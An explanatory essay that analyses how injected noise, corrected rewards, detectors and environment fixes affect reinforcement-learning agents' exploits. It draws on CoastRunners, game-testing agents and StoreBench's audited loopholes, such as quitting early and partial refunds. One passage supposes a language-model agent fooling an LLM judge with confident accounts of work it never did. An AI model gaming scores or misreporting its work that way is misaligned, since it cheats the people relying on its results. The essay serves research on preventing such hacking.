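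Other projects explicitly describe randomisation as a defence against exploits. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) varies the physics of a two-legged robot partly to keep the policy from exploiting quirks of the simulator. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the thrust, drag and inertia of racing drones by 10 percent and delays their commands by up to 40 milliseconds to keep the policies from memorising control sequences. The drone policies worked on real hardware without further training, which is good evidence that they respond to feedback but weaker evidence that the randomisation is the reason they do.

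## Observation noise and agents that filter it

Observation noise makes the agent less sure when to use an exploit, but the exploit still works. How much this matters depends on how much the exploit relies on perception and how long the agent can look before it has to act.

### Partial observability and memory

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot finding its way around an office building with unreliable movements and sensors. The robot sometimes stays where it is or goes too far, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. A separate function describes each fault. Control jitter changes the transition function T(s, a, s′), which is the probability that action a takes the robot from state s to state s′. Observation noise changes only the observation function O(s′, a, o), which is the probability that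 the robot then observes o.

A fixed list of inputs doesn't use observations, so it earns the same return under any amount of observation noise. The Brute would still fail, because its tree depends on exact screen images, but a program that played back the Brute's best list would score as well as before.

An environment is partially observable if the agent's observations don't fully reveal the state. An agent that reacts only to its latest observation then does the same thing in every corridor that looks alike. To do better it needs memory, which Kaelbling and colleagues summarise as a belief state: a probability for each state the world might be in. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

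b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ_s T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / c

where b is the old belief and c is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the agent calculates this correctly, nothing else about its past would help it to act.

In their example, an agent learns a good deal about where it is without seeing anything distinctive. Four squares lie in a row. The third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move east works 90 percent of the time and otherwise goes west. The agent starts out equally likely to be on any of the three identical squares, so it gives the fourth square a probability of 33 percent. If it tries to move east and doesn't see the goal, that probability rises to 45 percent, and after a second such move it reaches 74 percent.

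Memory is especially useful when the environment is predictable. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard et al., 2026) proves that a simple linear memory can reproduce the belief state exactly if the state changes deterministically, and that a similar memory can identify the state with almost no error if the changes are nearly deterministic. An Atari game without action noise is an extreme case, because an agent that remembers its own actions can in principle work out the state without looking at the screen. Observation noise alone is therefore a weak defence against exploits in such a game. Sticky actions would make the agent's record of its actions unreliable, so it would have to look at the screen.

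Neural networks can learn to use memory in this way. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) blanked each screen of an Atari game with probability one half. They compared DQN, which sees a fixed stack of recent frames, with DRQN, which sees one frame at a time but keeps a memory of earlier ones. In flickering Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, DRQN averaged 12.1 and DQN −9.9. When they then blanked fewer frames, DRQN's score rose, and it played almost perfectly when it could see every frame. An exploit learned through noise might likewise earn more reward once the noise stops.

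Pong was an outlier, and DRQN had no systematic advantage across the flickering games as a group. A stack of frames is also a short memory, so this result doesn't mean memory was useless. In *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026), agents choosing simulated drug doses gained little from memory when they could observe everything, but much more when the readings were noisy and one cell count was hidden.

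### Averaging over frames

The simplest way to filter noise is to average several readings. If the quantity doesn't change and the errors are independent, averaging n readings divides the typical error by the square root of n. Averaging 16 frames therefore cuts the error to a quarter, and collecting them takes about 0.27 seconds at 60 frames a second.

Suppose a character can leap into a seam in the floor and fall through to the exit. The agent sets the length of the leap exactly, but its reading of the distance to the seam has a random error with a standard deviation of 8 pixels. The glitch works if the character lands within 2 pixels of the seam.

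| Frames averaged | Time taken | Standard deviation of the error | Chance that the leap works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 s | 8 pixels | 20% |
| 4 | 0.07 s | 4 pixels | 38% |
| 16 | 0.27 s | 2 pixels | 68% |
| 64 | 1.07 s | 1 pixel | 95% |

If the seam is always there, the agent can stand still for a second, average its readings, and then leap with little risk. If the seam appears without warning for only four frames, the agent's chance of success is 38 percent. Noise therefore makes exploits less reliable when their window is shorter than the averaging time, but has little effect on most slower ones. An exploit that yields 100 times the intended return still yields 20 times that return on average when the agent acts on a single reading.

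A short window does not prevent an exploit if the agent can start measuring before the window opens. If a door closes on one exact frame every two seconds, an agent that has watched it for a minute can predict that frame. The agent cannot do the same for an enemy that drops its guard for one frame at random.

Filtering takes longer when the target moves at a constant but unknown speed, because the agent has to estimate the speed as well as the position. Fitting a straight line through 16 readings only about halves the error in the current position. Reducing the error to a quarter takes 63 frames, or just over a second.

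Engineers often use a Kalman filter, which updates a running estimate instead of storing every reading:

new estimate = prediction + K · (reading − prediction), with K = P / (P + R)

Here P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the reading's error. If the quantity never changes and the agent starts with no idea of its value, K is 1 for the first reading, then 1/2, then 1/3, and the estimate is the ordinary average of the readings. If the quantity drifts at random, old readings go out of date and the estimate's error levels off, however long the agent watches. If the drift per frame is a tenth of the reading error, it levels off at about 31 percent of the error of a single reading. An exploit that depends on something unpredictable is therefore harder to restore by filtering.

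In *Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2024) built Kalman filters into agents and trained them on nine simulated control tasks with noisy observations. These agents consistently beat agents without memory, and had the best or nearly the best final score in five of the tasks. In certain tasks, some other memory networks did no better than agents without memory, so an agent that can learn to filter noise doesn't always do so.

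In another experiment, the agent saw noisy numbers and had to decide whether their hidden average was above or below zero. It could request another number, at a reward penalty, or give its answer and end the episode. The agent with the Kalman filter learned to request more numbers when the noise was larger and fewer when the average was far from zero. An agent that sees a high-reward glitch has the same reason to observe more before exploiting it.

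### Errors that persist

Averaging works much less well when errors are correlated from frame to frame. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between errors one frame apart and shrinks by the same factor with each further frame. Averaging 16 frames then cuts the error by only 22 percent, and cutting it to a quarter takes about 295 frames, or nearly five seconds. Such slowly changing noise can therefore disrupt exploits with much longer windows than independent noise of the same size can.

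Averaging doesn't reduce an error that is fixed for the whole episode, such as a sensor that always reads 5 pixels too far. But the agent may be able to measure the error and subtract it, either by touching a wall whose position it knows or by using the glitch itself as a test. If the offset lies somewhere in a 20-pixel range and the glitch works within a 4-pixel range, five attempts spaced 4 pixels apart are enough to find it, provided the penalty for failing is small. If the noise shifts the whole screen by the same amount, the offset may not matter, because the observed distance between the character and the seam is unchanged.

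Designers who want to disrupt a glitch of known duration could therefore choose noise that changes too slowly for the agent to average out while the glitch lasts and too quickly for it to calibrate against beforehand. They would also have to check that the agent doesn't come to depend on the noise, as the light-seeking robot did.

### Exploits that need little perception

Some exploits barely depend on what the agent sees. A robot that collects points for standing still can keep its motors in one position. An agent needs only a rough idea of where things are to exploit the missing collision mesh or repeat the CoastRunners loop.

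In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) made simulated robots walk, hop and swim without any perception, by moving each joint back and forth in a fixed rhythm. An optimiser tuned about a dozen numbers that set the size, speed and timing of the movements. Across five robots, these open-loop gaits performed about as well as PPO, a standard learning algorithm, but not as well as SAC, a stronger one.

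The researchers then added noise to one of the robots' sensors. SAC's performance dropped quickly, PPO's dropped less, and the open-loop gaits didn't change. Random pushes, which disturb the robot's body instead of its sensors, made the open-loop gaits worse. These were ordinary gaits, but sensor noise and pushes would affect an exploit made up of rhythmic movements in the same way.

SAC handled the noise much better when it had trained with it. Raffin and colleagues conclude that it had learned to ignore the noisy sensor, which it didn't need for these tasks. Observation noise can therefore push an agent towards strategies that rely less on the noisy readings, and those may include exploits. Racing a boat around a course probably takes more accurate perception than circling in a lagoon. If so, noise on the screen would lower the return from racing more than the return from circling, giving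 the agent more reason to circle.

Flickering screens give some idea of how widely tasks differ in this respect. In Hausknecht and Stone's experiments, flicker barely changed DRQN's scores in Asteroids and Bowling but lowered them by 81 percent in Beam Rider and 86 percent in Frostbite. A small loss doesn't always mean that a task needs little perception, since the score of an agent that plays badly even without flicker can't fall much.

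### Early tests for memorisation

*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018), an early study of memorisation in robot control, included a test with observation noise. The researchers trained agents on between 1 and 100 fixed starting conditions and tested them on 100 new ones. In Thrower, where a simulated arm throws a ball into a box, agents trained on one or two starts did much worse on new starts, while agents trained on five did well. When the researchers added four decoy boxes, even agents trained on 100 starts did worse on new ones.

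They also corrupted the reward to see whether the agents would learn a false pattern. They divided the states into three groups and, with a set probability, multiplied the reward in each group by a random number between −1 and 1. Each start always had the same multipliers. Agents with one start learned the false rewards easily. With 100 starts there were too many false patterns to memorise, and the agents mostly learned the true reward. This suggests that variation between episodes may help, but the false rewards differed from one start to the next, whereas a real scoring flaw is usually the same in every episode.

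For the noise test, the researchers added random errors to the agents' observations only during evaluation. The table gives average returns in Thrower on new starts; returns closer to zero are better.

| Training starts | No noise | Variance 0.1 | Variance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −99.1 | −106.0 | −114.8 |
| 5 | −52.3 | −69.0 | −106.3 |
| 100 | −49.8 | −64.2 | −93.7 |

The agents with 100 training starts still did best, but the noise hurt their performance much more. At the higher noise level, their return fell by 44 points, compared with 16 for the agents with a single start. The noise therefore narrowed the gap between agents that had learned a general skill and agents that had memorised. In Reacher, where an arm has to touch a target, the same amount of noise made almost no difference to either group. A drop in score under observation noise mainly measures how much a policy uses its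 observations, so it is a poor test for unwanted strategies.

The agents in these two tasks had no memory to filter the noise with, and they couldn't adapt to it because it began after training. Zhang and colleagues didn't track an exploit either.

### Noisy users and noisy tools

A language-model agent observes messages from users and results from tools, such as a search of a shop's orders. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces NoisyAgent, a method that adds noise to both during training. Simulated users are vague, change their minds or add irrelevant details. Tools return errors, cut-off results, false information or clutter. The task stays the same and remains solvable.

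Most of this is observation noise, although it is harder to distinguish from control jitter than in a video game. If a tool processes a refund but returns an error message, only the observation is wrong. If the error means that the refund didn't go through, the disturbance is closer to control jitter.

The agent attempts each task many times, at first without noise. The program compares success rates with and without noise. When the gap falls below 5 percentage points, the program makes the noise harsher and more frequent, up to half of the attempts. It scores each attempt only against others of the same kind, noisy or noise-free, so that a good attempt under noise doesn't score poorly by comparison with easier successes without noise.

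The researchers trained two open models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and tested them on six kinds of customer-service and booking tasks. Compared with the same learning algorithm without noise, NoisyAgent raised average scores by 1 to 7 points out of 100 in noisy tests and by 0.5 to 3 points in clean ones. The table lists the smaller model's average scores on food-delivery tasks to show how each part of the method contributed.

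| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| Training without noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Mixed attempts, noise of fixed difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| Full NoisyAgent method | 21.50 | 22.25 |

Putting noise in every attempt undid most of the benefit of training, so the result depends heavily on mixing noisy attempts with clean ones. Gradually increasing the difficulty mattered much less, adding 1.5 points in the noisy test and 0.75 in the clean one.

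In noisy retail tasks, NoisyAgent made fewer tool calls than the model trained without noise (11.4 versus 13.7 per episode), so it wasn't coping with the noise by taking more readings. Chen and colleagues found that in 78 percent of the 23 noisy retail tasks that only NoisyAgent completed, the other model gathered everything it needed and then failed to act.

The researchers aimed for reliable performance and didn't measure exploitation. During training, another language model judged whether the agent had succeeded, and the noise didn't affect the judge's scoring rules. An agent that learned to persuade the judge by confidently describing work it hadn't done would need no tool results, so noisy tools would make honest work harder without removing the exploit. NoisyAgent's answers were about twice as long as those of the model trained without noise, in both noisy and clean retail tasks. The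 researchers interpret this as clearer communication, but a judge that favored long answers would have encouraged the same change. A different model judged the final tests and may have caught some tricks that worked on the first judge, but not any that worked on both.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often language-model agents of this kind exploit weaknesses in the evaluation of multi-step tasks with tools. On identical tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, exploited them far more often than the related model DeepSeek-V3. Running the same comparison on two copies of one model, one trained with NoisyAgent's noise and one without, would show whether the noise changes the exploit rate.

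## What noise costs in performance

Noise lowers the value of every strategy that needs precision, and legitimate skilled play often needs a lot of precision. Noise that makes a one-frame glitch fail too often to be worth attempting can do the same to a difficult jump, because its effect doesn't depend on what the designers intended.

### A walk beside a cliff

A standard teaching example shows this without any exploit. In Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, a player crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. The player loses 1 point for each move and 100 for a fall. Gymnasium sends the player back to the start after a fall, but suppose here that a fall ends the episode.

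The shortest path takes 13 moves and passes along the ten squares directly above the cliff. A path along the top row takes 17 moves and stays clear of the edge. If the player slips over the cliff with probability p at each edge square, the expected costs are

short path: 13 + 100 · (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰)

long path: 17

This ignores the moves that an early fall saves. The costs are equal when p is about 0.41 percent, or one slip in every 245 edge squares. At 1 percent, the short path costs 22.6 on average. The best policy then avoids the short path, even though it is legitimate, just as it would avoid an exploit with the same odds. The grid also has a 15-move path through the row in between, where a single slip doesn't cause a fall. With that path available, the edge stops being the best route at about half the 0.41 percent slip rate.

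The effect depends on the type of noise. If the noise replaces some moves with a random choice of the four directions, a quarter of the replacements on the edge send the player over it, so replacing 1.6 percent of moves is enough to reach the threshold. Sticky actions do almost no harm, because a player moving right along the edge can safely repeat that move. At a stickiness of 0.25, the short path takes about 14 moves on average and remains the best route.

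Suppose the grid has a bug, and a player who walks off the left side reappears on the right. One step left from the start then reaches the goal. This exploit needs no precision along the cliff, so random slips barely affect it. But the slips cause honest players to take the 17-move path, which widens the exploit's lead from 12 points to 16.

Drake University's *RL q learning*, a page of course material, compares two algorithms on the cliff grid. Both made random moves 10 percent of the time to explore. Sarsa, which accounts for its own random moves, learned the longer and safer path. Q-learning, which estimates the value of playing without them, learned the path along the edge and sometimes fell. If the environment injected the random moves instead, Q-learning's estimates would include the risk of slipping, which would also favor moving away from the edge.

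A second small example shows how much noise can lower the best possible score. *13.7 On-Policy Learning*, a section of artint.info's online textbook, lists the values of an agent's first moves at different rates of random exploration. If exploration is ignored, the best first move is up, with a value of 23.28. With 10 percent random moves, up is still best, but its value is 13.95. With 20 percent, the best move is right, and its value is 9.27, a drop of 60 percent from the original even though the agent chooses the best route for the noise it faces.

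### Four separate costs

Noise can reduce performance in four ways:

- Lower attainable score: the best policy under noise earns less than the best policy without it. On the cliff grid, the cost of a crossing rises from 13 to 17.
- Slower learning: the agent needs more training to reach a given score, or never reaches it.
- Higher variance: scores differ more between episodes, or between training runs with the same settings.
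- Mismatch: the agent keeps taking precautions after the noise has stopped. A player that still walks along the top row wastes four moves on every crossing.

Researchers have measured the last three in games and simulated robots, although a single score often mixes several of them. Measuring the first requires knowing the best possible policy, which researchers can calculate for a small grid but usually not for an Atari game. DQN's small losses under sticky actions suggest that the attainable score often falls only a little. The much larger drop in Montezuma's Revenge is weaker evidence about the attainable score, because that agent encountered the noise only after training.

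### Slower learning

Some of the performance lost under noise comes from failures in learning. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained the SAC algorithm on three simulated robots for a million steps each, adding random errors to either the observations or the actions. Even mild observation noise badly hurt performance on the two harder tasks, a running quadruped and a walking humanoid. Action noise caused a noticeable drop only at higher levels. The levels of the two kinds of noise aren't directly comparable, since the robot's physics absorbs some of the action noise before it affects the next state.

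With strong observation noise, SAC's estimates of future reward for the quadruped grew out of control, and training never recovered. Restarting the neural networks every 200,000 steps improved the final scores on the two harder tasks. Averaged over all three tasks, the restarts gave a larger relative improvement as observation noise increased. At least part of the loss from noise therefore came from problems in training rather than a lower attainable score.

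Bordne and Biedenkapp also cite a 2022 study by Glossop and colleagues in which agents learned to balance a pole on a cart. Agents that trained with observation noise did worse at every level of test noise than agents that trained without it.

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result in simple versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout. Some agents trained with injected noise and others without it, and then all of them played with noise. The researchers built 60 variants of the games by changing the layouts, how the ghosts and paddles behaved, and the amount of noise.

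The researchers injected noise into the transition probabilities. Before each game, the program drew a random number for each transition, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for low noise or 0.5 for high noise. It scaled these numbers down according to the number of states, added them to the original probabilities, and adjusted the results to sum to 1. Previously impossible events could then happen occasionally. Each agent trained for 1,000 games and played 10 test games after every 10 training games. The researchers averaged the results over 500 agents.

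The agents that trained without noise often scored higher in the noisy tests. With Sarsa, for example, they did so at both noise levels in all six PacMan variants whose ghosts tended to follow the player. The effect also appeared when the researchers made more meaningful changes, such as letting ghosts teleport. Bono and colleagues report consistent results for DQN in PacMan, using 50 agents and 10,000 training games.

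An agent that trained in the noisy game for long enough, with a method that finds the best policy, would do at least as well there as one trained without noise. The noise-trained agents had probably learned less from their 1,000 games. The noise also changed before each game and didn't systematically favour any action, so there was probably little about it worth learning.

Agents trained without noise did worse than those trained with it in some variants, including one PacMan maze. In these cases, the combinations of state and action that the two groups had tried typically overlapped less, so the noise-free agents may have lacked experience needed in the tests. Bono and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.43 in PacMan and 0.26 in Pong between this difference in experience and the gap in reward. But they define the gap as the noise-free agents' score minus the other group's, so the correlations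 should be negative to support their explanation, although the comparison of group averages does support it.

Designers who want to remove an exploit can't simply take the advice to train indoors, because the exploit would then work perfectly throughout training.

Noise in the reward can slow training without changing its end point. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses language-model training in which the program that checks answers makes mistakes. In its model, training approaches the same end point as it would with a perfect checker, as long as a measure of the checker's reliability stays above zero. It needs more steps, about twice as many when the measure is 0.5. Control jitter can change the end point, as it does on the cliff grid, which is also why it can remove an exploit. Random reward errors that average to zero slow learning but don't make an exploit less worthwhile, because they leave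 every policy's expected return unchanged.

### After the noise stops

Hausknecht and Stone compared two agents across 61 Atari games and found that the one trained with noise scored lower in the deterministic games but tolerated disturbance better. Both agents came from NEAT, a method that evolves small neural networks. One evolved in fully deterministic games, and the other with a 0.5 percent chance of a random action on each frame, or about one every three seconds.

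The researchers tested both agents with three kinds of disturbance:

- Up to 499 idle frames at the start of the game changed the first agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. They also hurt the second agent considerably.
- Random actions drastically reduced the first agent's scores, even at a rate of 0.5 percent.
- Repeating the last requested action for an extra frame hurt the first agent just as much, but had very little effect on the second.

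The second agent had therefore learned to handle disturbed actions but not unfamiliar starting positions. Its lower scores in the deterministic games don't reflect only lost skill, since the first agent could earn points by memorising sequences. The results are standardised across games, so they don't show how many points either agent lost in any one game.

Experiments with simulated robots show that noise during training doesn't always degrade an agent's performance once the noise stops, although Hausknecht and Stone argue that randomness from outside the game necessarily does. In *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning*, Khraishi and Okhrati (2023) trained three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and PPO) on five robot tasks for a million steps. They disturbed the observations or rewards, or ended some episodes early, but did not disturb the actions. Each disturbance affected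 between 1 and 100 percent of steps or episodes. All tests were free of noise.

The size of the noise greatly affected performance. The table shows the average change in return across the five tasks after training with observation noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Share of steps with noise | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −50.0% | −55.6% |
| 10% | −75.0% | −73.0% |
| 20% | −90.5% | −83.4% |
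| 50% | −98.1% | −94.4% |
| 100% | −96.9% | −92.3% |

PPO lost less, 55.1 percent with noise at every step. When the errors were a thousand times smaller and affected 10 percent of steps, SAC's return rose 14.6 percent on average.

A noise-free test can't show whether an agent scored poorly because the test differed from training or because it failed to learn. The SAC agent for a one-legged hopper scored 3,074 after training with half of its observations replaced by the previous one, slightly above the 2,928 it scored after ordinary training. When every observation was replaced during training, it scored 73. It may have learned to rely on a constant delay that was absent from the test, much as the light-seeking Khepera relied on extra noise, or it may never have learned to hop. A second test with the delay still on would distinguish the two.

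In Khraishi and Okhrati's best cases, noise during training raised the noise-free score. PPO's return for a two-legged walker rose 90 percent, from 1,806 to 3,425, when the program randomly multiplied the reward by between 0.8 and 1.2 on 5 percent of steps. SAC's return for a humanoid rose 34 percent with tiny observation errors at every step. They suggest that noise gives the agent more varied training data and encourages exploration.

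But these gains come from the best of 90 combinations of noise type, size and rate for each algorithm and task. Even if noise had no effect, the best of 90 averages would typically exceed the true average by about 2.5 standard errors. For the PPO walker, that is about 950 of the 1,619 points gained. Some gains also came from noise that seems too small to matter. Reward errors with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised SAC's average return by 15.7 percent when they affected 5 percent of steps, and lowered TD3's by 34.3 percent when they affected 10 percent. Rewards in these tasks are often thousands of times larger than the errors, so much of both changes may be chance.

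The effect of noise on learning speed also varied between tasks. When the reward was scaled by between 0.5 and 1.5 on 1 percent of steps, a simulated cheetah trained with SAC passed the final score of the agent trained without noise in less than half the training. The humanoid learned more slowly with the same noise. It scored 2,793 after 400,000 steps, compared with 4,420 without noise, but finished with the higher score, 5,394 to 4,072.

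In *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025), networks trained without action noise learned faster and ended slightly more accurate than those trained with it, though every version eventually performed well in noise-free tests. The networks learned a simple control task with a supervised method, so noise was less useful for exploration than it might be in reinforcement learning.

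Mixing noisy and clean training can reduce the loss in performance, as it did for the language models that Chen and colleagues trained. Performance could still fall slightly when noise first appeared, but the model then adapted and outperformed the one trained without noise.

### Higher variance

Two strategies with the same average score can differ greatly in reliability. At the slip rate where both cliff paths have an average penalty of 17, the long path's penalty is 17 every time. The short path's penalty is 13 in 96 percent of crossings and 113 in the other 4 percent, a standard deviation of about 20. Training on the expected return treats the two paths as equal, although designers may strongly prefer the reliable one.

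Noise can reduce or increase the variation between training runs. In Khraishi and Okhrati's experiments, tiny reward errors at every step cut the standard deviation of SAC's cheetah scores from 1,707 to 260 and raised the average by 24 percent. In a task where a robot arm pushes an object, tiny observation errors on half the steps lowered SAC's score from −23 to −67 and raised the standard deviation from 2 to 102.

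Variation between runs makes moderate losses in performance hard to detect. Without noise, the humanoid trained with SAC scored an average of 4,072, with a standard deviation of 1,913 across five runs. If scores varied as much with noise, researchers would need about 180 runs with noise and 180 without for a 10 percent drop in the average to equal two standard errors. Each run took Khraishi and Okhrati about a day and a half.

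## Correcting the reward or the environment instead

Noise changes how often an exploit works. Designers can instead change the reward it earns, by correcting the score or penalising exploits they detect, or they can fix the environment so that the exploit no longer works. These remedies can leave legitimate play unaffected, whereas noise often makes it worse. But someone has to find the exploit first, or build a detector that recognises it.

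### What each remedy changes

Suppose a simulated delivery robot can walk through a wall that should be solid, and the shortcut lets it deliver five times as many parcels as the intended route. The table gives each expected return per episode as a multiple of what the intended strategy earns without any remedy.

| Remedy | Intended strategy | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 |
| Control jitter that costs each strategy 10 percent | 0.9 | 4.5 |
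| Corrected score that pays only for parcels carried past a checkpoint on the intended route | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty that cancels the reward when a detector catches the exploit, which it does 90 percent of the time | 1 | 0.5 |
| Solid wall | 1 | 0 |

With the jitter, the exploit still earns five times as much reward as doing the task as intended, because walking through a wall takes no precision. Each of the other remedies makes the intended behavior earn more than the exploit.

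The penalty works only if the detector is good enough for the size of the prize. If an exploit pays R times the intended return and the detector catches it with probability d, the exploit stops being worthwhile when

(1 − d)R < 1

The detector has to catch more than 80 percent of cases for the shortcut, and more than 99 percent for a glitch that yields 100 times the intended return.

Designers can make up for a weaker detector by adding a fine on top of the lost reward. With R = 100 and a 90 percent detection rate, a fine of 10 times the intended return is enough. But fines also hurt honest agents if the detector wrongly flags them. If it flags 1 percent of honest episodes, the fine has to be slightly more than 10 times the intended return, and honest agents lose about 11 percent of their return.

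### The boat in the lagoon

CoastRunners shows that a score can reward the wrong behavior even when the game has no bug. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the company included the game in an internal racing benchmark, assuming the score would reflect how well an agent raced. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The agent's loop in the lagoon scored more than was possible by completing the course normally, even though the agent kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

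OpenAI doesn't report a test with noisy controls, so we can only infer the effect of jitter. If the agent made 15 decisions a second, a stickiness of 0.25 would delay its commands by about 0.02 seconds on average. Delays that short should make the boat miss only an occasional target. The boat also kept looping despite fires and collisions, which probably disturbed it more than a slightly late turn would. The loop would therefore probably still be worthwhile for the agent under moderate jitter.

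The loop scored only 20 percent more than human players, so it would fall behind them if jitter took away more than a sixth of its points and left racing unaffected. Jitter would probably lower racing scores too, since a boat on the course also has to steer towards targets and around obstacles.

If an episode lasts long enough, a bonus for finishing would still let the agent circle in the lagoon, because it could leave just in time to reach the finish and collect both rewards. Rewarding each target only once per lap would work better, because the agent would gain nothing from the lagoon after its first circle.

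Designers often add rewards for intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn, which is called reward shaping. In Krakovna and colleagues' article, DeepMind (2020) uses CoastRunners to illustrate that such rewards can change the best policy unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward gives each state x a value Φ(x) and pays the agent for the change in that value:

extra reward = γΦ(x′) − Φ(x)

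Let Φ be the distance along the race course. If the discount factor γ is 1, the extra rewards over an episode add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. A boat that circles back to the same place therefore gains no extra reward overall, however many times it circles.

OpenAI suggested several ways to avoid writing the score by hand. The agent could imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish the race. People could rate its episodes, and OpenAI thought that a very small amount of such feedback might have prevented the circling. Or a program could infer a "common sense" reward from many similar games. OpenAI pointed out that an inferred reward can be wrong. An agent trained on racing games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might learn that leaving the road doesn't matter, even where the stakes are much higher. A neural network that computes the reward may also give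 high scores to strange situations that correspond to no sensible goal.

Skalse and colleagues' theorem that almost any imperfect score is hackable in principle also applies to corrected scores. But the theorem covers every possible policy, including those that choose at random. The conference version of their paper, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, shows that every finite set of policies has non-trivial pairs of rewards that can't be hacked. It is therefore possible for a score to rank honest play above each exploit on a list. The theorem only rules out a general guarantee for the policies that aren't on the list.

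### Searching for exploits before training

An agent that exploits whatever raises its score makes a useful tester. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at the games company Electronic Arts built small test levels with deliberate faults and trained agents to reach goals in them using controller-style inputs. The agents earned reward for moving towards a goal and lost as much for moving away, so they gained nothing by going back and forth.

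That reward prevents loops like the one in the lagoon, but even a well-designed reward can't make up for a flaw in the environment. The reward encouraged the agents to walk through the wall with no collision mesh, because doing so got them to the goals sooner.

The researchers plotted the agents' positions. Early in training the agents spread out over the whole level, and later they converged on the shortcut. In another level, the agents found all five places where a character could get stuck. These places appeared on the plot as clusters of positions where episodes had timed out. A scripted tester that follows a navigation map is likely to miss such places. The learning agents had no information about how people were meant to play, which the researchers consider an advantage for finding exploits.

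On five machines, the agents could perform 30,000 actions a second, about as many as 3,000 human players. They needed 88 million frames to reach 80 percent of the maximum reward in the level with the faulty wall, which takes about 50 minutes at one action per frame. After a change to the game, testers can often retrain the agents with little extra work, whereas they may have to rewrite a script.

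These were small levels with known faults, so the experiment doesn't show how many bugs the agents would miss in a full game. A missing wall is also easy to find, because an agent only has to walk into the gap. Agents that explore partly at random will rarely find a bug that requires a sequence of 20 exact inputs. Noise in the controls would hide such bugs, so testers looking for them should leave it out, as *Go-Explore* did in the search that found the treasure room curse.

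### Keeping a test for every exploit

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) describes a more systematic process. Its environment is a simulated online clothing store that a language-model agent runs for 30 days to a year. The agent sets prices, orders stock, ships goods and handles returns. Business results make up 70 percent of its score, reliable service 20 percent and attendance throughout the task 10 percent.

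The researchers audited 756 trials from an early version and searched the code for further loopholes. The table lists some of what they found.

| Exploit | Effect before the repair | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting early | An agent that left after 5 of 60 periods got full marks for attendance; 16 agents walked off | Unplayed periods count as absence |
| Ending with open orders | In 478 trials, the agent escaped at least five obligations without a fine | A final settlement enforces everything that was due |
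| Refunding only 80 percent | The agent got full credit for handling the return | Credit depends on the share refunded |
| Relisting old products | Agents made 201 free listings in 38 trials, avoiding a fee and a limit | The fee and limit apply whichever tool the agent uses |
| Pricing decoys | A cheap size that was out of stock attracted customers to expensive ones | Only sizes in stock affect demand |

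Some agents may have benefited from these loopholes by accident, since they weren't told how the scoring worked, at least in the main evaluation. An agent that ran out of time would also have escaped its open orders.

For each exploit, the researchers changed the environment and added a regression test, an automatic check that fails if a later change brings the exploit back. They also wrote a scripted policy that tries every exploit on the list, and they run it whenever they recalibrate the scores. The calibration fails if the scripted policy beats an honest policy.

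After the repairs, this exploiting policy averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while three honest trading policies averaged between 0.46 and 0.76. Trying every known exploit had become worse than idling, since a policy that attended every period and did nothing scored 0.10. But the exploiting policy only replays a list of known exploits, so its low score shows that the repairs work against those exploits, not whether a learning agent could find others.

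Raghuvanshi and colleagues have some evidence on that question. On one task with a pass mark of 0.72, 300 episodes of random search scored at most 0.21, and 300 episodes of a search that kept improving its best attempt reached 0.40. They also trained a language model for 1,080 episodes on separate tasks, which raised its average score on the main tasks from 0.14 to 0.37. Most of the improvement came from shipping orders on time and dealing with returns, as the designers wanted. A stronger agent or a longer run might still find something these searches missed.

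Random variation in the store wouldn't have closed these loopholes. Customer demand and supplier prices in StoreBench already vary at random, but an agent that refunds 80 cents on the dollar doesn't need to predict either. Control jitter would also be a poor defence, because an agent whose refund arrives one step late still keeps the other 20 cents.

The audit also found two faults that hurt honest agents. One, which affected 4,965 returns, meant that if an agent refunded a customer in instalments, the return never counted as resolved, even when the customer got all the money back. The other rounded full refunds up by a fraction of a cent, so the payment system rejected them while accepting smaller refunds. Repairing these faults made honest play more rewarding, which noise rarely does.

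Repairs complicate research because they change the environment. Raghuvanshi and colleagues were still releasing fixes while they collected results from human players, so the 33 results they kept came from four versions of the store.

### Penalties and filtered training data

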